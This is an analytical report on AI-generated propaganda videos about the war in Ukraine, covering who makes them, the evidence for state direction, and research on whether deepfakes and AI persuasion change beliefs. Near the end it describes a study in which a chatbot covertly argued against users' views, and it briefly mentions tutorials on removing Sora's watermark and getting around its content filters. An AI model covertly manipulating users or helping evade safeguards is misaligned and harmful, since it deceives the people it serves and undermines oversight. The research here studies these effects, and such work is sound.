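- **State-encouraged:** outsiders run the operation, and the government encourages it, for example when officials repeat its messages.
- **State-shaped:** outsiders run it with some state support, such as informal contact with officials.
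- **State-coordinated:** the government coordinates the outsiders and helps them, often covertly.
- **State-ordered:** the government commands outsiders who act on its behalf.
- **State-rogue-conducted:** officials take part without their government's knowledge or approval.
- **State-executed:** the government uses its own staff and resources.

Public posts can be enough to show state encouragement, but evidence of coordination or orders is usually in private records, which outsiders rarely see. In the framework's most detailed example, a campaign about Ukrainian corruption, the analysts combined several kinds of evidence and still gave a range for the state's role, from state-shaped to state-coordinated.

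### The case for state direction

When fake videos of mass surrenders near Pokrovsk spread on TikTok in November 2025, the CCD said the accounts posting them showed signs of a network created to promote Kremlin narratives abroad, according to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering' is spreading*. The CCD called the videos the informational component of the Russian military operation. It later identified a network of anonymous accounts that posted AI-generated videos of children to demoralise Ukrainian soldiers, according to UNN's *Russia scales up distribution of AI-generated manipulative videos featuring children on TikTok*.

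UNN's article on the surrender videos mentions captions in various foreign languages but does not say what the signs of coordination were. The Molfar Intelligence Institute describes more specific signs, according to Euromaidan Press. The same video appears at the same time on dozens of new or empty accounts. In its first hours it gets hundreds of views and likes, along with near-identical comments from empty, stolen or foreign-language accounts. The comments are better evidence of coordination than the copies, because a stranger may repost a popular clip to gain followers but has little reason to arrange fake praise for someone else's clip. However, commercial spammers also buy fake engagement.

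Large networks on this subject had existed before. In mid-2024, Texty.org.ua investigated about 2,000 fake TikTok accounts that promoted a single hashtag against mobilization.

The scripts also recur. In December 2025 the CCD warned of AI-made soldiers delivering what RBC-Ukraine called "personal confessions from the front line". On 19 November 2026 the CCD exposed another fake confession, supposedly by a soldier of Ukraine's 104th territorial defence brigade. Russian outlets had spread it, according to UNN's *россияне выдумали "признание" бойца 104-й бригады ТрО* (2026). This pattern could come from one team using a template or from many people copying a format that works, as is common on TikTok.

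Channels linked to the state have shared the videos, which is stronger evidence of state involvement, though mainly in distribution. The Telegram channel "Rezident", which carried soldier clips, belongs to a group reportedly linked to the GRU's 85th centre, according to an OpenMinds report cited by GADMO. If the link is real, part of the Russian state helped to spread the clips, but the GRU could have found them online rather than commissioned them.

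Sensity AI's public posts add little about who makes and directs the videos. The company describes synthetic media in the war as a "programmable and repeatable component" of hybrid warfare, but this doesn't identify who is responsible, since anyone with a text-to-video model can produce videos that way. Its post on the kill chain also lists "overt attribution" among the things that the intended effects do not require. That may be true, but a government needs attribution to impose sanctions.

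### What The Insider's documents contain

On 21 October 2026 the Russian outlet The Insider published an investigation based on hacked correspondence between Russia's Presidential Administration and the Social Design Agency, a contractor that produces propaganda for it. The agency runs Doppelganger, the operation that uses copied news websites. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a team of hundreds, set up in 2022 under Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy head, and Ilya Gambashidze, the agency's founder.

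In early 2023 the Kremlin started a separate campaign against Ukraine, first code-named "Uganda", according to Texty.org.ua's *Як працює російська мережа фейків Doppelgänger для дискредитації України* (2026). It aimed mainly to discredit Ukraine's military and political leaders, split its elites, demoralise its army and disorganise its population. Alexander Kharichev was responsible for disinformation about Ukraine.

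These aims closely resemble the messages Sensity found in the videos three years later. The resemblance is only limited evidence of a connection, because almost any country at war would want its enemy's soldiers to despair and distrust their officers. But the documents establish that a state campaign with this purpose existed and that officials supervised it.

The agency had a manual for making fakes, which its staff called "augmented reality". Its methods included adding computer graphics to real footage, swapping faces with deepfakes, dubbing a video with a new script, and filming people in front of a plain screen so that the background could be replaced. Staff could also hire actors. They filmed some scenes abroad and others in Russia, with props that made the setting look German, Italian or British. dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026) describes a deepfake example from the manual,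 an image of Germany's military attaché at the parade in Moscow. Lyndell adds that strategists used AI to identify the most sensitive issues in each country.

The use of actors and face swaps fits Sensity's finding of Russian actors with Ukrainian soldiers' faces, but it fits the clips from November 2025 less well, since a text-to-video model doesn't need an actor or a set. Neither dekoder nor Texty.org.ua mentions text-to-video models or weeping soldiers. The slides on the Ukrainian campaign that Texty.org.ua reproduces date from mid-2024, more than a year before OpenAI released Sora 2.

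The agency could probably have made the videos. An earlier leak, reported by VSquare, contains its claim to have produced 4,641 videos in the first four months of 2024. At that rate, 1,000 videos would take about 26 days. Recorded Future's *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA’s Influence Operations* (2024) concludes that the agency was almost certainly behind an operation that had used videos with AI-generated voices since at least December 2023.

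However, a contractor may exaggerate its success in reports to its client. Gambashidze boasted to the Presidential Administration that Doppelganger had become the only way to influence the Western public without being labelled Russian propaganda, and dekoder notes that it is unclear how much of this was self-promotion. A contractor might also take credit for other people's work.

Even with the leaks, it can be hard to tell who made what. The Insider attributes a false story about Zelensky buying yachts to Doppelganger. But the story appeared in English on DC Weekly, a site Dougan founded, and gnidaproject considers Dougan a key contractor for Storm-1516 in that period. Two teams under the same officials may have shared the work, or each may have reported it as its own.

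Leaked records link some other fake videos to the state more directly. One video imitated a media report and claimed that Zelensky had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* cites documents that tie that campaign to the Social Design Agency. In chats analysed by gnidaproject, the Presidential Administration official Sofia Zakharova and a contact using the name "Edward Bernays" shared a report on a campaign about Zelensky's supposed corruption. The report mentioned 17 to 19 "counterparties" that had spread the stories, and highlighted the reach of articles debunking them. The researchers conclude that Storm-1516 at least coordinated its work with Zakharova. They mention no similar messages about videos of weeping soldiers.

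The leaks make it quite likely that state contractors produced some of the videos that Sensity collected, because the contractors had the assignment, the methods and the staff. But the leaks do not show which videos they made, or whether these were a small or large share of the collection.

### The case for looser origins

Two analysts who looked at the soldier videos from November 2025 were more cautious than the CCD. Pablo Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told AFP that the creators "carefully erase" their tracks. He said the profiles sharing the clips were mainly "pro-Russian or benevolent accounts" in different languages and countries, and did "not necessarily show signs of coordinated activity". Alice Lee of NewsGuard would not rule out coordination, because the videos were often remarkably similar across platforms and languages. But she said there was no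 clear evidence of it, and some users might just be trying to make money on TikTok.

Neither analyst ruled out a Russian operation. Both studied accounts that quickly disappeared, and the missing evidence may have disappeared with those accounts. The CCD could also be right about the accounts it examined while Maristany de las Casas was right about the people who reposted the clips in French or Polish.

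Amateurs could also have removed the watermarks. While the videos were spreading, AFP found numerous online tutorials, many in Russian, on how to remove Sora 2's watermark and get around its content filters.

The account that posted the weeping conscript, @fantomoko, does not fit well with a campaign against Ukraine. Detector Media reported that on 4 November 2025 it also contained figures in uniforms with a Russian flag. This mixture, together with the faces of well-known streamers, looks at least as much like the work of someone mocking the streamers or trying out whatever drew an audience as like propaganda. A propagandist could still have posted the Russian figures as a test or as cover.

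### Coordinated, but for whom?

The clearest example of a coordinated network without a demonstrated state link is a group of 26 YouTube channels that DFRLab identified. The channels published AI-made political news in English and Russian, with synthetic presenters and automated narration. Many videos mixed summaries of real events with invented ones, such as strikes on military infrastructure in the Polish city of Rzeszów. Some video descriptions still contained a language model's suggestions for further edits.

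The channels showed strong signs of coordination. They published near-identical videos, and some clips on one channel carried another's branding. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. Several of them focused on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then moved to Ukraine, and some later moved on to Iran. DFRLab thinks this pattern is consistent with testing which conflict attracts the most viewers.

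A state could have an interest in all three subjects, but a business that makes money from views is the simpler explanation. The profit motive is also unproven, because DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether the channels received any of the revenue.

Part of the total of nearly two billion views may come from earlier videos that had nothing to do with the war. The total covers the channels' lifetimes, and the network seems to have turned some old channels into AI content farms in 2025. The oldest account dates from 2007, and one channel has more than half of the views.

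The case matters because people also cite synchronised posting and copied videos as evidence of a Russian campaign. Such evidence can show that one group runs several accounts, but not whether the group works for a ministry or for itself.

Videos of weeping soldiers also appeared during the war between the United States and Iran. In the PolitiFact article *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, Tuquero (2026) found them on the 11 accounts with fake American service members. The accounts' videos had 29.6 million views in total. In one, a woman surrounded by snow tells her parents not to worry and then asks whether she has earned a follow. In another, a man cries about home and then promotes a "shop link".

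Some of these accounts appeared around the time the war began. One Facebook page linked to a site with job listings for a maritime company, and the phone number in the site's registration had previously been connected to fraud. A political operation seems unlikely to be behind appeals like these.

The American clips show that people make such videos without orders from the Kremlin, but not that the Ukrainian ones have the same origin. The weeping conscript in one Ukrainian video begs for help and doesn't ask viewers to follow an account. The motive for the American videos isn't always clear either. Many of the accounts did not appear to seek money, and Facebook said that the pages it removed were not earning any through its own programmes.

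The fake Polish soldiers of July 2026 are harder to explain by profit alone, because their attacks on Ukraine, the EU and the Polish government suit Russia and would not obviously attract more viewers than videos of soldiers crying. NASK and the CCD linked the videos to Russia, but the OECD's record of this, which has an AI-written summary, uses only the phrase "Russian-linked" and gives no evidence. That phrase could cover anything from a contract with Moscow to a Polish account owner who likes Russian Telegram channels. Polish critics of Ukraine and the EU could also have made the videos themselves with a text-to-video model.

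Pro-Ukrainian TikTok channels have also posted AI-made clips, which show Russian soldiers complaining. AFP's journalists doubted that real Russian soldiers would complain so openly. Nobody has shown that the Ukrainian state ordered these clips, and few people would assume it from the content. The same caution should apply to clips that favour Russia, although Russia's record of state-run disinformation makes it more reasonable to suspect state involvement.

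### The flag-raising videos

The best-documented study of who posts AI videos about the war examines faked flag-raisings, which differ from the videos in Sensity's report. Russian soldiers had been raising flags on camera since at least September 2025, often after slipping into places their army did not control. Analysts who map the front from published footage could mistake such a video for evidence of an advance. In the summer of 2026, some Russian sources stopped sending soldiers and used AI to add them to the footage instead.

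That summer, the Institute for the Study of War suspected 35 videos of being AI-altered, and detection software confirmed at least 10 of them with high confidence. The institute thinks the true number is probably higher, because the software sometimes misses changes that a trained observer can see.

The village in the background is usually real and in the right place. The makers probably film frontline settlements to give the AI model reference material. Several milbloggers supplied maps or landmarks to help people verify the location. The visible errors are in the soldier or the flag. In one video from 27 July, a serviceman outside the village of Bilyi Kolodiaz has impossible proportions and suddenly disappears. In another, a flag melts into a roof. The makers reduce the risk of detection by panning and zooming so that the soldier is visible only briefly, or by cutting from a close-up of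 him to a wide shot of the village.

The software identified Sora and Seedance, a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, as the tools used. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website in April, before the count began. If the identification is right, the makers of new Sora clips most likely used the programming interface that OpenAI kept open for other software.

At least 10 Russian regiments and brigades feature in the suspected or confirmed videos, but some may not have made any, since a milblogger can credit a unit with a victory without asking it. The channel Voin DV credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with capturing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. The brigade had a motive to accept the credit. In March, a Ukrainian military observer reported that the brigade's superiors had investigated it and found exaggerated claims of captured ground.

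The video from Bilyi Kolodiaz credited the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment. Three days later, a source who covers Russia's northern forces claimed that Colonel General Yevgeny Nikiforov, who commands those forces, had dismissed the commanders of the regiment and its first battalion because of the footage. If true, this is evidence against an order from above, at least in that regiment. Nikiforov may have objected to being deceived, or only to the embarrassment after both Russian and Ukrainian sources noticed the giant soldier. A Russian milblogger suggested that the original recording came from a private chat used by the unit's commander, but that would not establish who altered it.

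Other evidence suggests involvement at higher levels of the Russian military and government. The official Telegram channel of Russia's 3rd Combined Arms Army posted at least two suspected synthetic videos, and some of the footage the institute examined came from the Ministry of Defence and the state news agency TASS. At a staged meeting with commanders on 3 July, Putin made exaggerated claims about the town of Kostiantynivka. At least four suspected or confirmed synthetic videos of flags in the town appeared that day and the next. A Putin aide then said that Putin had emphasised the town's capture in a call with President Trump on 4 July.

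The institute says the videos are made through a "grassroots effort" by several milbloggers and some units, and that making them is not a centralized or standard army practice. It also calls their use part of "a deliberate cognitive warfare campaign" to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both judgements can be right if milbloggers and ambitious officers produce the clips and senior officials benefit from the impression they create.

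But the word "campaign" implies more common planning than the evidence shows. Four videos in two days could result from instructions, or from several people reacting to the same presidential speech. The institute's own suggestion that some units were trying to deceive their leaders is also evidence against a common plan. On NATO's scale, different videos would get different labels. A post on an army's official channel would count as state-executed if the army's leaders approved it, a faked report by a regimental commander as state-rogue-conducted, and a milblogger's clip that officials repeat as state-encouraged.

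None of this necessarily applies to the videos of weeping soldiers. The flag videos add Russian soldiers to real landscapes to claim territory, and milbloggers and official channels post them under their usual names. Most of the videos Sensity describes show an invented Ukrainian complaining, and they first appear on anonymous accounts. Sensity also finished its study before the institute began its count.

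The two types occasionally overlap. In spring 2026, a video purported to show Ukrainian troops from the 81st brigade surrendering and raising a Russian flag in Piskunivka, a village in the Donetsk region. The CCD called it an AI fake, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall*. In late August, Russia's chief of the general staff claimed that Russian forces had captured what seems to be the same village, and detection software flagged several scenes of Russian soldiers there as AI-altered.

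### Which records would settle it?

An anonymous TikTok account gives outsiders almost none of the technical data that can link a fake news website to its operator. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for sites that helped the Russian broadcaster RT evade EU sanctions, it compared registration data, servers and the codes that websites use to count visitors. It attributed a site to RT only if at least two technical indicators matched. The records that could show who is behind a TikTok account belong to the platforms, the AI companies and the people who pay for or order the videos.

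TikTok can see the phone numbers, devices and internet addresses behind an account. A VPN can hide the address, but a single device logging in to 40 accounts is strong evidence of coordination. In an earlier case, in 2023, DFRLab's *Massive Russian influence operation targeted former Ukrainian defense minister on TikTok* and the BBC exposed a network that accused Oleksii Reznikov of corruption in at least seven languages. TikTok then announced that it had removed "a covert influence operation originating from Russia", according to the BBC's *Ukraine war*.

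TikTok had identified the country from its records but was still investigating who was behind the network. Almost three years later, Texty.org.ua's account of The Insider's documents linked Doppelganger to false stories about Reznikov's property in Cannes, Dubai and Madrid. This suggests that the agency was likely behind the network, though it ties the agency to the stories and not necessarily to the TikTok accounts.

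Platforms seldom publish the technical data behind such announcements, according to NATO's framework, so outsiders have to trust the platforms. OpenAI and ByteDance could provide an independent check if they kept records linking each clip to the user who generated it, the prompt and the payment card. A user who requested videos of weeping Ukrainians, Russians and Americans in the same week was probably after views, but that motive is unlikely for a user who requested videos of 200 Ukrainians in eight languages, each with a script about corrupt officers.

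According to the framework, payments are often the strongest evidence and also the hardest to obtain without help from the police or the companies. They could distinguish between the two main explanations, because platforms and advertisers pay a content farm, whereas a client pays a contractor. A maker could have both sources of income, so advertising revenue would not rule out a client.

Only a document from whoever ordered the videos, such as an order, an invoice or a progress report, could show that the state directed them. It would have to identify particular videos or accounts, as the papers on the Dubai apartment apparently did. @fantomoko would be a good account to start with, and investigators could search the Social Design Agency's leaked files for its name. TikTok has confirmed deleting accounts that appeared to be behind the videos of weeping soldiers, and Sora's watermark shows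 that many of the clips were generated with OpenAI's tool.

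## Do the videos change morale, trust or support for Ukraine?

No published study appears to have measured how the videos affect viewers. Arguments that they work rely on their makers' apparent aims, opinion polls, or experiments with other material.

Sensity AI expects the videos to tire soldiers, reduce civilians' trust in the state and the army, and weaken Western support for Ukraine. It adds that videos of fake encirclements make soldiers expect threats that do not exist, so they judge their situation less accurately. According to Ukrinform, the CCD also sees the videos as an attempt to make people doubt evidence in general.

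Sensity's post lists the effects on each audience under the heading "Intent", and neither it nor the CCD's statement includes measurements of them. The full study may include some, but Sensity would probably have advertised a measured effect. The Cipher Brief nevertheless reported that, "per Sensity's analysis", the aim of information chaos "is largely being achieved". Sensity's public posts, which describe aims and methods, do not support that claim.

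### Why the claim is hard to test

Sensity AI says the intended outcomes do not require mass belief in falsehoods or viral success. It could therefore maintain its claim even if researchers found that most viewers recognise the videos as fake. If they found that few people watch any one clip, Sensity could answer that the effect comes from many clips. The absence of mutinies and panic would not count against the claim either, because Sensity does not expect them.

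The post also lists "psychological fatigue" as one of the conditions for the outcomes, although fatigue is the main outcome it predicts in soldiers. Many Ukrainian soldiers are exhausted after more than four years of full-scale war. If they would be exhausted without the videos, their exhaustion isn't evidence that the videos have an effect.

The claim can still be tested, because an effect that builds up through repetition should grow with exposure. Of two otherwise similar groups of soldiers, the one that sees more of the videos should trust its officers less, and the gap should widen over the months. The claim about false threats is even easier to check, because researchers could compare soldiers' estimates with the actual front line. Soldiers who watch many fake encirclements should overestimate the risk of encirclement in their own sector.

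Researchers could test the videos' effects by hiding them from a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and leaving the other half's feeds alone. This would be more acceptable than showing troops fake videos of despair, which no commander would agree to for a study.

Such an experiment might need to be very large. Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers normally differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. That is about 120 people per group for an effect of 0.36 and about 13,600 for an effect of 0.034, both taken from a 2026 experiment on AI persuasion described below. Questioning the same people before and after they watch the videos would considerably reduce the number needed.

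### What the polls show

Most Ukrainians still trust their army. The Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian research institute, interviewed 1,200 adults between 2 and 8 April 2026. According to Kyiv Security Forum's *About War and Peace* (2026), which presents the results, the percentage who trusted the Armed Forces was 84.3 points higher than the percentage who distrusted them. Trust in the institutions responsible for defence had stayed very high over recent years, and two thirds of respondents expected Ukraine to win the war.

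Trust in other institutions was much lower, with a balance of +5.2 for the president, −47.1 for the government and −76.2 for the recruitment centres. Just over half of respondents thought that events in Ukraine were heading in the wrong direction. These results are compatible with Sensity's claim about civilians, which concerns the state and the command more than the soldiers. But people also have direct experience of recruitment centres, and someone who has watched recruiters take a neighbour off the street can distrust them without seeing a fake video.

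The most relevant poll results are about General Oleksandr Syrskyi, commander-in-chief until July 2026, because many of the videos accuse commanders of wasting lives. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asked about him in January and May.

| Survey | Trusted Syrskyi | Distrusted him | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIIS, January 2026, via Interfax-Ukraine | 46% | 40% | +6 |
| Razumkov Centre, April 2026 | 41.6% | 46% | −4.4 |
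| KIIS, May 2026, via Kyiv Post | 52% | 36% | +16 |

The April dip probably comes from combining two pollsters' results. The Razumkov Centre, for example, offered a neutral answer, which can change how the other answers divide. In KIIS's polls alone, trust in Syrskyi rose by six points from January to May. If the January survey was about as large as May's, which had 1,015 respondents, the margin of error on the change is roughly 4.4 points, so the rise is probably real.

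That rise doesn't refute Sensity's claim, though it counts against the idea that the videos were destroying trust in commanders. The change between the two polls reflects everything that happened between them, and nobody knows what it would have been without the videos, when trust might have risen by eight points.

The Razumkov Centre's balance of trust in Zelensky was lower in November 2025, when the videos of weeping conscripts spread, than in April 2026, but a poll cannot separate the videos' effects from those of other events that month. Anti-corruption investigators exposed a kickback scheme at the state nuclear company Energoatom that involved people close to the president. Russian strikes were also causing long power cuts, and Pokrovsk was falling.

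Other causes of changes in morale and trust continued into 2026. Ukrainians' trust in American security guarantees fell from 39% to 27% in three months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian trust in US security guarantees falls from 39% to 27%* (2026). The article also reports a warning that disappointment with Europe could weaken the will to keep resisting. In July, thousands of people protested against the removal of the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Zelensky dismissed the commander-in-chief, Syrskyi, five days after the protests began, according to OSW's *Change of commander-in-chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (2026). Survey questions about trust in the commander-in-chief now refer to his successor.

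Ordinary polls are also too small to detect a modest effect. A pollster would need about 39,000 respondents in each of two surveys to detect a one-percentage-point change reliably.

Desertion is hard to link to the videos, even though it records what soldiers do instead of what they tell an interviewer. Ukraine already had a serious desertion problem in 2024, well before the wave of Sora clips, and soldiers also leave because of losses, exhaustion and the lack of a fixed end to their service. Official counts depend partly on how readily commanders report absences. Most importantly, no published study appears to have tracked what soldiers at the front watch, so researchers cannot tell whether those who desert saw more of the videos than those who stay.

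The videos' effect on Western support for Ukraine is also hard to isolate. The clip of the weeping conscript drew at least 1.8 million views on a Hungarian X account, but Hungary's government had already opposed military aid to Ukraine for years.

### Can a deepfake influence someone who knows it is fake?

Some experimental evidence supports Sensity's claim that the videos can affect people who do not believe them. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 participants in total. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional official seemed to admit taking a bribe. In the third, people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

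The table gives the percentage of participants who thought the person was guilty and explained this by referring to the video.

| Experiment | Video | No warning | Warned that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe (second experiment) | Fake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe (second experiment) | Real | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat | Fake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Eating meat | Real | 83.3% | 78.9% |

The warning helped a lot, but about half of the warned participants still relied on the fake. In a control group, which saw the bribe video with noise over the confession, the figure was 10.4%. Even participants who believed the warning were influenced. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake with a warning agreed that it was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

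This result may partly reflect the study's design. Carter does not exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have answered as they would about a film character, whose crimes are part of the story even though an actor performs them. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations. A Ukrainian soldier knows much more about his officers and may give a fake much less weight.

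Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with 1,250 people in Britain in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-made witness accuse a local politician of being the driver. The video raised their estimate of his guilt, and a deepfake warning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

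The witness spoke with a British accent in one version of the video and an Indian accent in the other. The researchers expected British viewers to find her less credible with the Indian accent, but viewers found her more credible and thought the video was less likely to be fake. One possible reason is that people notice the faults of synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. If this also holds for languages, Ukrainians would notice odd speech in a soldier video that Germans reading the subtitles would miss.

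The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* identified eight earlier studies in which deepfakes measurably affected beliefs. In one, a deepfake of a politician damaged people's opinion of him even when they did not find it credible. But *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found that visible faults and distortions can make a video less credible, so the crudest soldier clips probably have less influence than the best ones.

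All of these experiments measured opinions about a particular person or claim, usually minutes after one viewing. They make it plausible that a viewer who knows the soldier in a video is fake will still think a little worse of Ukrainian officers, but they do not show that the viewer becomes tired, fights worse or deserts.

In late 2025, experienced officers in a NATO exercise ordered an attack on a fictional region after seeing a deepfake news report, according to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*. The account comes from Reality Defender, which sells detection software and supplied the deepfakes. The exercise also did not test Sensity's claim, because the officers acted on a false report they believed, whereas Sensity expects the soldier videos to work slowly, even on viewers who don't believe them.

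### Does repetition wear people down?

The best-established result from decades of psychological research on repetition is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analysed the answers of 567 people at intervals from a few minutes to a month. Repeated statements averaged a truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones, and the effect was present at every interval. Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, also found the effect when they showed 165 people posts that resembled Instagram's, and found no sign that visible like counts changed it.

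These results support Sensity's emphasis on repetition, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* explains that the typical experiment uses statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know. A German who knows nothing about Pokrovsk is similarly unlikely to know whether a claim that thousands have surrendered there is true. A soldier defending the city is likely to know, but he may be as ignorant as the German about a sector 200 kilometres away.

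The experiment closest to a real propaganda campaign found a smaller effect. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) used false posts from two American campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about a planned pandemic. Some of their 1,200 participants saw a message repeated word for word, others saw versions that ChatGPT had rephrased, and a control group saw unrelated posts. The rephrased posts are fairly similar to dozens of slightly different videos of weeping soldiers.

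Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief in the false claims across the whole sample, but the rephrased posts made people think slightly more of the public agreed with the claims. They also increased belief in the exact claims more among Republicans, who were already more inclined to believe them, than among Democrats. If soldier videos work the same way, they would mostly strengthen existing suspicions and make defeatism seem more common than it is. The second effect could matter in an army, because a soldier's willingness to hold a position depends partly on whether he expects the men beside him to stay.

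Seeing a fake again also gives people another chance to recognise it. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge whether 40 videos from each of two collections were real or fake, and told them the correct answer after each one. They then judged the same videos again in a new order. With perfect memory they would have scored 100%, but their accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. They changed their answers on roughly three videos in ten, sometimes from right to wrong.

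Participants had to remember many videos, 80 in all, and the 40 fakes were older deepfakes of people talking. Even so, the small improvement suggests that viewers may remember a soldier's face longer than they remember that a fact-checker exposed him as fake.

### More propaganda, but not more persuasive

The best evidence from a real operation concerns text. DC Weekly, the fake American news site that John Mark Dougan founded, mostly copied other outlets' articles word for word until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. Some articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions, such as to be cynical about NATO. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the switch as a natural experiment and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

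The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier period before the switch to AI, and its articles covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, but the timing makes AI the most likely cause.

They then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before the switch and ten it published after. Both sets raised readers' agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish far more without noticeably changing how convincing individual articles were.

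If the same is true of video, text-to-video models mainly help their users make many more videos of fake soldiers. A video of an actor in a borrowed uniform might be just as moving. But publishing 2.4 times as many articles would not have 2.4 times the effect unless the articles reached more people or each additional one influenced readers further, and Wack and colleagues did not measure the site's actual influence on its readers.

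### Why the chatbot experiments do not transfer

After describing the videos, The Cipher Brief cites experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* in which AI shifted political attitudes by about 10 points in some settings. It concludes, "This is not a projected threat. It is a measured effect." The experiments did measure an effect, but they tested chatbots, so they don't show whether the videos change attitudes.

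In the *Nature* experiment, people talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that American voters moved by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than campaigners usually achieve with video adverts. A clip of a weeping soldier is more like an advert than a chatbot conversation, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect from the videos.

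A chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI was more persuasive, largely because it could produce more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. These findings may not apply to a ten-second video of a man crying, which contains almost no information and cannot reply to anyone.

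Participants in such experiments also have to hear the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. One group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

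The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated the question as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The covert version largely failed because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never had such a conversation. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would be only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

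The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test, a conversation about social media moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Velez and colleagues did not test videos either, so their result does not show that videos of fake soldiers have no effect. The covert chatbot's main obstacle was that it had to wait for users to raise the subject, but TikTok can show a weeping conscript to someone who has never mentioned the war. The videos also appeal to pity and fear in a country under attack, whereas few Americans have strong feelings about basic income. But the experiment shows that a laboratory result can be a poor predictor of what happens outside the laboratory. To estimate the effect of the soldier videos, researchers would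 need to know how many each person sees, and nobody has published this for Ukrainian troops.

The wider evidence on AI persuasion is similar. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI is highly persuasive in studies but argues that there is no evidence of it working outside them. This may be partly because such effects are hard to detect. For example, a one-point shift among Hungarian voters would be nearly impossible to detect but could decide a close election.

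Deception may also be the wrong thing to look for. Daepp and eight co-authors (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and people who make or combat propaganda in India. They concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main source of its impact. They also found that the word "deepfake" strongly influences which threats defenders expect and prioritise.

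### Doubt about real footage

The CCD's largest claim is that Russia wants people to stop trusting evidence altogether. Researchers call the benefit a wrongdoer gets from such distrust the liar's dividend. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* that the more the public knows about deepfakes, the easier it becomes to deny a real video. The dividend requires that people come to doubt real footage and that somebody guilty escapes blame because of that doubt.

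In the study *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos after learning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% marked just the one fake, while nearly half marked more than one video and so mistook at least one real video for a fake.

There is less evidence for the second part. In the bribe experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, a false warning that the real confession was a deepfake reduced the share of participants who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%, but each group had fewer than 40 people. In the influencer experiment, the drop was under five points and the difference in ratings of guilt was not significant. The warning also seemed to come from the platform, and people might be less willing to believe the same claim from the accused.

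Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) used five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians can recover support by calling a true scandal story fake. They recovered some support when the evidence was a written report, but the tactic was largely ineffective against video. The researchers ran the experiments before realistic text-to-video models were widely available, so the excuse may have become more believable since.

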